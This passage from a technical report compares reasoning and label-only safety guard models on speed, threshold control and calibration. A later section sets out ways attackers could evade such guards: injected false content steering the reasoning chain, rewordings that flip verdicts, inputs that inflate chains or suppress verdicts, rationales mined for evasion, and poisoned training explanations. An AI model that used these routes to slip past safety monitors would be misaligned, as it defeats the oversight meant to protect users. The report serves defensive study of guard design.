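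Eco saves 26 to 28 tokens per verdict. At the speed Na measured, that is a little over a second out of roughly ten, which hardly changes how an operator can use the guard. Its average loss in F1 is small, but the losses are larger on images without text. Liu and colleagues list limited token efficiency as a weakness of their method and suggest pruning or routing as future work. Much shorter chains may be possible, since the text guards that Sreedhar and colleagues trained on one-sentence chains of about 15 tokens matched those trained on 300-token chains. At Na's speed, 15 tokens would take about 0.6 seconds.

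CoLaGuard replaces written reasoning with six internal steps. Sai and colleagues report that this cut the time per check from 4,408 to 342 milliseconds at 8 billion parameters and from 3,801 to 319 milliseconds at 3 billion, compared with GuardReasoner models that have about the same F1.

The six internal steps account for less than a third of CoLaGuard's remaining time. Without them, the 8-billion-parameter guard still took 236 milliseconds, more than twice as long as Llama Guard 3, which is the same size. Longer labels are probably one reason. CoLaGuard writes about 13 tokens per verdict and Llama Guard 3 about 4, and nine extra tokens at 15 milliseconds each would take about 135 milliseconds. A shorter label format might therefore save about as much time as the internal steps take. However, CoLaGuard no longer gives a written explanation, and Sai and colleagues warn that this may make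 biases learned from its training data harder to detect.

A third approach is to let the operator switch the reasoning on and off. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety* (2026) is the model card of a guard for text and single images, released in June 2026. According to the card, this version adds explicit support for reasoning and custom safety policies, modelled on an earlier text guard. The launch announcement calls the reasoning an optional "think mode". The earlier guard's card, NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview*, documents the two settings. The guard gives its labels directly when reasoning is off, which keeps delay low. When reasoning is on, it first writes a reasoning chain, which NVIDIA recommends for debugging, audits and understanding how the guard applies a custom policy.

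Being able to switch reasoning on and off lets an operator use it only where it helps. The two-mode guards that Sreedhar and colleagues trained gained most from reasoning under CoSA's unusual policies. An operator with ordinary rules could leave reasoning off for live traffic and turn it on when a moderator opens a case. The second run would produce an explanation from the same model, but it might reach a different verdict from the one the moderator is reviewing.

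### What a threshold controls

Many label-only guards produce a score between 0 and 1 as well as a label. They flag a message when its score reaches a threshold, which the operator can set. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but lower recall.

The choice matters because harmful requests are rare in most products. Suppose that 1% of a million requests are harmful. A guard with a 5% false-positive rate blocks 49,500 of the 990,000 harmless requests, nearly five times the number of harmful ones. At a 1% rate, it blocks 9,900, so even if it caught every harmful request, about half of everything it blocked would be harmless. An operator who blocks requests automatically therefore needs to know what share of harmful requests the guard catches at a very low false-positive rate, which an F1 score at the default threshold doesn't show.

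For a guard that generates text, the usual score is the probability it gives to the word "harmful" where the label belongs. A label-only guard computes this probability directly from the input, while a reasoning guard computes it after writing a chain of reasoning that usually supports one label. Once the guard has written "an owner who follows this answer could badly hurt the pet", the word "harmful" is almost certain to follow, even if the case looked doubtful at first.

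The doubt has moved into the choice of chain. With *X* for the prompt, *S* for the response, *R* for the chain and *Y* for the labels, the guard's overall probability is an average over all the chains it might have written:

$$P(Y \mid X, S) = \sum_R P(R \mid X, S)\; P(Y \mid X, S, R)$$

Suppose 70% of the possible reasoning chains for a borderline input lead to "harmful" with a score of 0.99, and the rest lead to "unharmful" with a score of 0.01. The average score is about 0.70, which correctly reflects the uncertainty, but an operator who runs the guard once sees either 0.99 or 0.01.

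Sampling several chains and averaging their scores would capture some of the uncertainty that a single chain's score misses, but it would take several times as much computation. The gain might be small for GuardReasoner-VL, because two chains for the same input rarely led it to different verdicts.

### Recall at a strict setting

*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues at Apple, 2025) measured how much this matters for text. It compared the same models with and without a written chain of reasoning on safety classification of prompts and responses, and on hallucination detection, in which the model judges whether an answer agrees with a reference text. The models included ordinary language models, models built for reasoning, and a Llama-3-8B that the team fine-tuned on the text-only GuardReasoner corpus.

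The team scored both modes the same way. They had the model write its answer up to the label. They then took the probabilities of the two possible labels and rescaled them to add up to 1. Finally, they raised the threshold until the false-positive rate was at most 1% and measured recall. The table gives averages over nine safety benchmarks, weighted by size. The last column averages the scores from the two modes.

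| Model | Accuracy: no chain | Accuracy: chain | Recall at 1%: no chain | Recall at 1%: chain | Recall at 1%: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 77 | 80.6 | 40.0 | 13.8 | – |
| Llama-3-8B, prompted | 80.0 | 77.7 | 31.8 | 29.5 | 31.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 78.6 | 78.9 | 33.5 | 21.7 | 34.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, prompted | 79.4 | 81.9 | 32.6 | 30.4 | 33.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, prompted | 80.5 | 81.8 | 36.1 | 24.1 | 33.0 |

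For the fine-tuned model, writing a reasoning chain raised accuracy by nearly four points but cut recall at the strict setting to about a third of its level without one. In the example of a million requests, the model would wrongly block up to 9,900 harmless ones in either mode, but it would catch 4,000 of the 10,000 harmful ones without a chain and only 1,380 with one. Allowing a false-alarm rate of 5% raised recall with a chain to only 46.0%.

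The size of the loss varies a lot. Without fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B lost only about two points. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on safety explanations raised its recall at the strict setting by 8.2 points without a reasoning chain but lowered it by 15.7 points with one. This result matters most for reasoning guards, because their developers train them on explanations of this kind.

The fine-tuned model's results at its default threshold help explain the loss. With a reasoning chain, it caught 76.9% of harmful inputs and wrongly flagged 15.3% of harmless ones. To lower that false-positive rate to 1%, the operator has to set a threshold that removes more than nine in ten of the false alarms. But most scores, including those of wrong verdicts, lay between 0 and 0.1 or between 0.9 and 1, so a threshold high enough to exclude the false alarms also excludes most of the harmful inputs. Without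 a chain, more scores fell between 0.3 and 0.7, and wrong verdicts tended to have lower scores.

Chegini and colleagues also traced how the model's confidence builds as it reasons. They stopped the chain after each token, made the model give a label, and recorded its probability. For one harmless message from ToxicChat, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% at the start to 99% at the end. The average over all false positives rose steadily too. Some of that rise was unavoidable, because the team selected cases that ended in a wrong "unsafe" verdict, so the probability had to finish above one half. It finished close to certainty, which is more informative than the rise itself.

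The single case is also relevant to Na's argument that a guard's verdict is fixed before it reasons. The model would have passed the message at the start but flagged it after the chain. In another of the team's comparisons, reasoning more often changed the verdict from flagging to passing. Without a chain, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters wrongly flagged 1,095 safe inputs. The chain corrected 705 of these and added 63 new errors. Reasoning can therefore remove many false alarms at the default threshold but make the remaining ones harder to remove by raising the threshold.

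### Attempts to restore control

The most promising remedy that Chegini and colleagues tested is to average the scores from the modes with and without a chain, weighting them equally. On CovidQA, a set of questions about COVID-19 for hallucination detection, averaging gave QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, a recall of 79.2% at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 70.6% with a chain and 26.6% without. The gain was much smaller on the safety benchmarks, where averaging beat the mode without a chain by at most 1.3 points on the four prompted models in the table and did 3.1 points worse on Qwen2.5-32B. Averaging also saves no time, because the guard still has to write the chain.

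CovidQA is an exception to the pattern because reasoning alone greatly improved recall there. QwQ-32B with a reasoning chain wrongly flagged only 2.4% of the faithful answers at its default threshold, so the operator had few false alarms left to remove. A guard whose scores sit at the extremes can work well if its default false-positive rate is already close to what the operator wants, but the operator can't adjust that rate much.

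The team also tried telling the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least a certain percentage sure. With that threshold at 90%, recall on ToxicChat at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ-32B and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think, another reasoning model. This instruction adds almost no overhead, but both models still did better overall without a chain of thought.

Asking the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 worked poorly. With reasoning, QwQ-32B's average recall at the strict setting was 15.5% using stated confidence and 16.8% using label probabilities. Without reasoning, it was 10.0% and 30.6%. Recall using stated confidence was zero on several benchmarks. Models tend to repeat a few values, so many inputs share the same score and the operator can't place a threshold between them.

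Ordinary recalibration doesn't help either. As Na explains, recall at a fixed false-positive rate depends only on how the scores rank the inputs, and stretching the scores so that 0.99 becomes 0.8 doesn't change that ranking. In his text study, recall at a 1% false-positive rate was 44.8% for the label-only LeanGuard and 10.1% for the reasoning guard. *Reasoning's Razor* found a similar result in a more controlled comparison.

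### The same problem with images

For images and text, the evidence comes from one test of GuardReasoner-VL 3B. Na found that 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1, and that at a false-positive rate of 1% the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall. He gives no matching figure for ResponseGuard, so the test does not show how much better a label-only guard for images would do at this setting.

Low numerical precision may have made the result worse. Na ran the models in bfloat16, a compact number format in which the largest value below 1 is about 0.996. If he also computed the scores in that format, 0.9985 and 0.9999 would both round to 1, and any information in their order would be lost. Extreme scores don't reduce recall if they still rank the inputs correctly. Recomputing the scores in a more precise format would be an easy way to check whether the guard's own ranking is the problem.

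Na does report how well ResponseGuard's scores match its accuracy. He sorted its verdicts into groups *b* by confidence and compared the average confidence in each group with the share of correct verdicts:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\big|$$

Here *n* is the number of verdicts in a group and *N* is the total. An expected calibration error (ECE) of 0 would mean that the guard's confidence matches its accuracy at every level, so that it is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. ResponseGuard's ECE was 4.3%, and a simple rescaling reduced it to 1.5%.

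Good calibration on a benchmark doesn't necessarily carry over to live traffic. Suppose half of the test inputs are harmful and a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of harm, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 1% of live messages are harmful and everything else stays the same, those odds shrink by a factor of 99, so the same score means about an 8% chance of harm. An operator should therefore choose the threshold on a sample of real traffic.

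### Sending only uncertain cases to a reasoning guard

A graded score lets an operator combine the two kinds of guard. A label-only guard checks every message. Its high-confidence verdicts stand, and the remaining messages go to a reasoning guard or a person. The label-only guard goes first because it is fast and its score can identify doubtful cases. If a reasoning guard scored nearly everything at 0 or 1, its scores would be a poor basis for choosing which cases to pass on.

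Na tested the first part of such a system. When ResponseGuard gave no verdict on the half of the cases where its confidence was lowest, its error rate on the rest fell sharply.

| Input | Error on all cases | Error on the cases it kept |
|---|---|---|
| All | 17.2% | 5.5% |
| Text | 15.3% | 4.1% |
| Images | 20.1% | 8.4% |

Its average confidence was 0.895 on text and 0.835 on images, so it would defer more often on images, which is sensible because its error rate is higher there.

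Whether the whole system improves depends on how the deferred cases are handled, which Na did not test. The overall figures imply that ResponseGuard would have got about 29% of them wrong. If a reasoning guard got 20% wrong, the combined error rate would be about 12.8%, down from 17.2%. If it also got 29% wrong, the second stage would add delay without reducing errors. The doubtful cases for one guard may well be hard for another, especially if both have trouble recognizing what an image shows. A person might do better on these inputs, but could review only a small number.

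Deferring half of all messages is also expensive. If the first guard takes *t*₁ seconds, the second takes *t*₂, and a share *q* of messages goes to both, the average time is

$$t = t_1 + q\,t_2$$

With Na's timings, deferring half of the messages (*q* = 50%) gives an average of 5.1 seconds per message, and a million messages need about 1,424 GPU-hours without batching. Deferring 5% reduces the average to 0.57 seconds and the total to about 159 GPU-hours. Most of the saving therefore depends on deferring very few messages. Na's error rates are for deferring half, and they would probably improve less at 5%.

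Na suggests using the reasoning guard only on prompts with ambiguous intent, before the VLM answers, and using the label-only guard to check the answer as it streams. An ambiguous prompt then adds a single delay of several seconds. If an audit requires an explanation, a separate model could write one later, although it would be explaining another model's verdict.

An operator could also use the reasoning guard to review only the requests that a label-only guard flags. Suppose the label-only guard catches 80% of the harmful requests in the earlier example, with a false-positive rate of 5%. It flags 57,500 of the million requests, and the reasoning guard needs about 162 GPU-hours to check them. This review could remove many of the 49,500 false alarms, but it would not catch the 2,000 harmful requests that the label-only guard missed.

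## What new weaknesses does the reasoning step open to attackers?

Most inputs in the tests so far were not tailored to a particular guard. An attacker can study how a guard behaves and adjust an input until it passes. All guards are vulnerable to this, but a reasoning guard also writes a long text before its verdict, and the attacker can influence what that text says, how long it gets and whether it ends in a verdict.

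### Untrusted content in the chain

A reasoning guard describes the material it judges, and its later steps build on that description. If a message or photo contains a false statement about what a bottle holds, the guard may repeat the statement in its reasoning and then treat it as fact. The statement can then affect the verdict through the reasoning as well as directly through the input. False statements can also mislead a guard that outputs only a label, so this doesn't prove that reasoning guards are easier to fool.

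One defence is to instruct the guard to treat the content as evidence, not instructions. In Omni-UBench, Wang and colleagues tell every model to ignore whatever the user asks for and only assess its safety. Because all the models received this instruction, the results don't show how much it helps.

*Capability-Routed Guard* (2026) describes a more elaborate design that protects reasoning models but does not itself classify content. It separates the authorized task from untrusted context, sets the amount of reasoning according to risk, checks the chain of reasoning for consistency and falls back to a low-risk option. Success rates for attacks on the reasoning were often near 100% against unprotected models, but at most 15% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini with this protection. A guard model can use only part of this design, because the untrusted content is what it has to judge.

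*GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports a test of injected text meant to make a text guard's output uncertain, and none of the types tried worked reliably. This is encouraging, but the developers were testing their own system with standard patterns, and an attacker might tailor the text to the guard. A literature search found no comparable test of a reasoning guard for images.

Liu and colleagues expect GuardReasoner-VL to do worse on indirect attacks against computer-use agents, which are models that operate a computer for a user. These agents read third-party web pages and files, which may contain hostile instructions even when the user's request is innocent. GuardReasoner-VL classifies a user's prompt and a model's response, and its format has no separate place for third-party material. Its training on samples that combine a harmful item with a harmless one may help it detect such instructions,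 but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

### Why a stable verdict can still be fragile

In Na's test, a text guard wrote several chains of reasoning for the same input, and the majority verdict rarely differed from the original one. The test measured random variation on a fixed input, so it doesn't show how well the guard resists an attacker who changes the input.

Let *p*(*x*) be the share of possible chains for input *x* that end in "harmful". Two random chains disagree with probability

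$$D(x) = 2\,p(x)\,\big(1 - p(x)\big)$$

Suppose *p* is 0.97 for a harmful request and 0.03 for a reworded version that is just as harmful. The disagreement is 5.8% for both, so each verdict looks stable, yet the guard catches one version and passes the other. With *A*(*x*) for all the inputs that would serve the opponent's purpose equally well, security depends on the worst case:

$$\min_{x' \in A(x)} p(x')$$

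Resampling gives no information about this minimum. An average over a benchmark doesn't either, because the opponent needs only one version that passes.

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) shows that guards for text can change their verdicts even without an attacker. The researchers added harmless Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful requests, as a system does when it looks up documents before answering. The added text changed 10.9% of the verdicts on requests, and 72% of those changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. On responses, 8.4% of the verdicts changed. The researchers ran the guards at temperature 0, which always picks the most likely next token, so rerunning an unchanged input should almost always give the same verdict.

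Three of the five guards were Llama Guards, which output only a label. The other two were GPT-oss models, general reasoning models from OpenAI that the team prompted to act as guards. The GPT-oss models were the most stable on requests, but the smaller one was the least stable on responses, where about 15% of its verdicts changed. Raising their reasoning effort helped only marginally. This comparison tests reasoning more directly than the one with Llama Guard, because the model stays the same.

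### Can reasoning see through a disguise?

The opposing argument is that reasoning makes a guard more robust, because a guard that has written "this story is a cover for a request for instructions" can then judge the request itself.

Some developers of text guards have relied on this idea. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes X-Guard and MrGuard, which use reasoning to handle less common languages. X-Guard also targets messages that switch between languages to avoid detection. But its developers trained it on new data in 132 languages, which could have helped a label-only guard too.

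*GuardrailAgent* provides more direct evidence from a test against an adaptive attacker. The system compares each prompt with a store of known attacks and analyses the prompt itself. Rewording the attacks made the comparison fail more often, yet overall detection improved. The developers suggest that the rewording weakened other patterns that their analysis tool relies on. The second kind of check helped here, but the test doesn't isolate the effect of written reasoning.

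Guards that reason show little clear advantage on standard text benchmarks. In a comparison by Sai and colleagues, the label-only WildGuard scored an F1 of 88.9 on WildGuardTest prompts, which include adversarial ones, while the reasoning guard GuardReasoner 8B scored 89.2. On HarmBench prompts, WildGuard scored higher, at 98.9 to GuardReasoner's 91.9. Sai and colleagues use such scores to describe CoLaGuard, their own guard with internal reasoning steps, as robust, but they leave tests against attackers who adapt to the guard for future work.

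For images, Omni-UBench can be used to compare guards built from the same model, Qwen2.5-Omni 7B. The first four rows show the percentage of harmful inputs caught. The last row shows the percentage of harmless pictures wrongly flagged when paired with a phrase common in jailbreaks.

| Input | Untrained | Label-only | OmniGuard | GuardReasoner-Omni | MiMo-V2.5 (311B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request written in an image (FigStep) | 75 | 100 | 77 | 95 | 90 |
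| Scrambled request in an image (MML) | 13 | 100 | 9 | 67 | 95 |
| Other visual jailbreaks (RTVLM) | 70 | 97 | 44 | 99 | 60 |
| Compositional harm (SIUO) | 29 | 32 | 8 | 73 | 58 |
| Harmless picture, jailbreak phrase | 45 | 88 | 3 | 74 | 25 |

A guard that recognized disguises would score high in the first four rows and low in the last. OmniGuard comes closest to this pattern on FigStep, where it caught 77% of the harmful images and flagged only 3% of the harmless ones. This is the best evidence in the benchmark that a reasoning guard can tell a disguised request from an innocent one with similar wording. But on MML, which scrambles the request, OmniGuard missed nearly all the harmful requests.

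The label-only guard and GuardReasoner-Omni caught far more attacks on MML but also flagged most of the harmless pictures, so they may be reacting largely to the phrases. The label-only guard's perfect scores are also less impressive because it had trained on some of the same attack families.

On compositional harm, GuardReasoner-Omni scored 41 points higher than the label-only guard. It also flagged 21% of ordinary questions about images, while the label-only guard flagged none, so up to about half of the 41-point difference could come from flagging more inputs of every kind. OmniGuard also reasons, but it caught only 8% of the compositional harm.

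All these attacks were fixed in advance, so the scores measure how well the guards handle known disguises. The shared instruction may also have caused the reasoning guards to answer without reasoning. A fairer test would use each guard's own instruction and let the attacks adapt to it.

### Long chains and missing verdicts

Longer reasoning chains take more compute, and the input can affect how much the guard writes. If a tenth of the traffic led GuardReasoner-VL 3B to write ten times its usual 213 tokens, the average would rise to about 405 tokens and the compute used to generate chains would nearly double. Its training reward may add to the problem because it favours longer chains when a label is wrong, so inputs that confuse the guard could also make it write more. This risk rests on argument alone, as the literature search found no published test of how far a hostile input can lengthen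 a guard's chain.

An operator can cap the length of the reasoning. CoLaGuard always takes six internal steps before it outputs its labels, so its length is already fixed. For a written chain, a cap also cuts off reasoning about difficult but legitimate inputs. The system could force a label at the cutoff, but Chegini and colleagues observed that a guard's likely label can change late in a chain, so the forced label may differ from the one the guard would have reached.

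A guard returns no verdict if its reasoning reaches the length limit and the system doesn't force a label, or if it puts its labels in the wrong format. GuardReasoner-VL's reward discourages bad formatting, but the safety score is 0 both for an unreadable output and for one with two wrong labels. Training therefore scores a missing verdict no lower than a wrong one, though the two have different consequences in a product.

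The operator has to choose what happens next. Let *m* be the share of inputs without a verdict, and *f* the share that the guard flags when it does give one. The share blocked is

$$\text{default to pass: } (1-m)f \qquad\quad \text{default to block: } m + (1-m)f$$

Suppose a guard normally catches 80% of harmful requests, and an attacker stops it from giving a verdict on 30% of them. If the system lets through requests that have no verdict, it catches only 56% of the harmful ones. If it blocks them, it catches 86%, and the attacker gains nothing from the failures.

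Blocking every request that ends without a verdict also blocks some harmless ones. If 1% of harmless requests end this way, the system blocks 9,900 of every 990,000, in addition to ordinary false alarms. Retrying would produce a verdict for some of them if the failures are random, but it won't help when the input itself causes the failure.

Neither the GuardReasoner-VL paper nor Omni-UBench's scores show how often guards fail to give a verdict, and the search for this report found no figure elsewhere. The reasoning guards' recall of zero on enciphered text could mean that they answered "safe" every time, or that some outputs were unreadable and counted as misses.

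Strict defaults also matter because an attacker may want the guard to block innocent people. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) found in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* that altered copies of harmless images can trigger false alarms in image-text guards, including the reasoning guard ShieldVLM.

### What a rationale gives away

Attackers can use the rationale for a blocked message to avoid the next block, even if it was provided to help honest users appeal. An "unsafe" label with a category code identifies the rule that applied, while a full rationale also identifies which detail of the image or text led to the verdict. This concern is plausible, but the search found no experiment on how much easier a guard becomes to evade when users can read its rationales.

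An operator can keep the reasoning chain for moderators and show users only the rule and a short, general reason, but this gives users with a genuine complaint less to respond to. Hiding the chain also offers little protection when the guard is public. Liu and colleagues released GuardReasoner-VL's models, code and data, so anyone can run it and read its chains.

*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* describes a text guard that gives its verdict without writing a reasoning chain and reconstructs an explanation only on request. This leaves fewer explanations to store and protect, but an explanation shown to a user would still reveal how the guard applies its policy.

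### Corrupted training explanations

An attacker who tampered with the reasoning chains that GPT-4o wrote for GuardReasoner-VL could teach the guard a bad argument while leaving every label correct. Tampering with a shared corpus could affect several guards. CoLaGuard and Na's text models all use the original GuardReasoner's corpus, although Na's label-only models don't use its reasoning chains.

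The closest measurement is Na's test with randomly corrupted labels, which covered only text guards that output a label without reasoning. LeanGuard lost 0.81 F1 points for each additional 10% of labels corrupted, and a smaller T5-based model lost 1.55. Na argues that established methods for training on noisy labels have no straightforward equivalent for free-form reasoning.

Random errors are also a milder test than deliberate tampering, because an attacker could concentrate on one topic. Altering 600 reasoning chains would affect only 0.5% of GuardReasoner-VL's corpus, and the average F1 might hardly change even if the guard became unreliable on that topic. The search found no study that deliberately corrupted the rationales used to train a guard.

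Developers can have another model audit the reasoning chains, as Zhu and colleagues did for GuardReasoner-Omni. This takes extra computation for every sample. An audit that checks whether a chain supports its label can also miss samples where both are wrong in the same way. ProGuard's main version avoids the risk of corrupted chains by learning without written explanations, although it still depends on AI models for its category labels.

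### A label-only guard in parallel

Running a label-only guard alongside the reasoning guard addresses several of these weaknesses. The label-only guard writes no reasoning that an input could steer or lengthen, and it can supply a verdict when the reasoning guard doesn't. Na suggests that light guards can run beside other safety checks. By his timings, adding ResponseGuard to GuardReasoner-VL 3B would increase GPU time by less than 1%, and the combined system would be no slower than the reasoning guard alone.

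The main drawback of using two guards is more false alarms. If the system blocks whatever either guard flags, and each has a false-positive rate of 5%, the combined rate is between 5% and 10%, depending on how much their false positives overlap. The gain in recall depends on how much their misses overlap. Two guards that catch 80% and 70% of harmful inputs would together catch 94% if their misses were independent, but only 80% if the second guard caught nothing that the first one missed.

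ResponseGuard and GuardReasoner-VL were trained on the same inputs and labels, so they probably miss many of the same cases. A guard trained on different data would be a better partner, but it also needs to read the whole input. LeanGuard matches a 1-billion-parameter reasoning guard while reading only 512 tokens, but Na notes that most public benchmarks are short or put the decisive content early, whereas an attacker could put it later.
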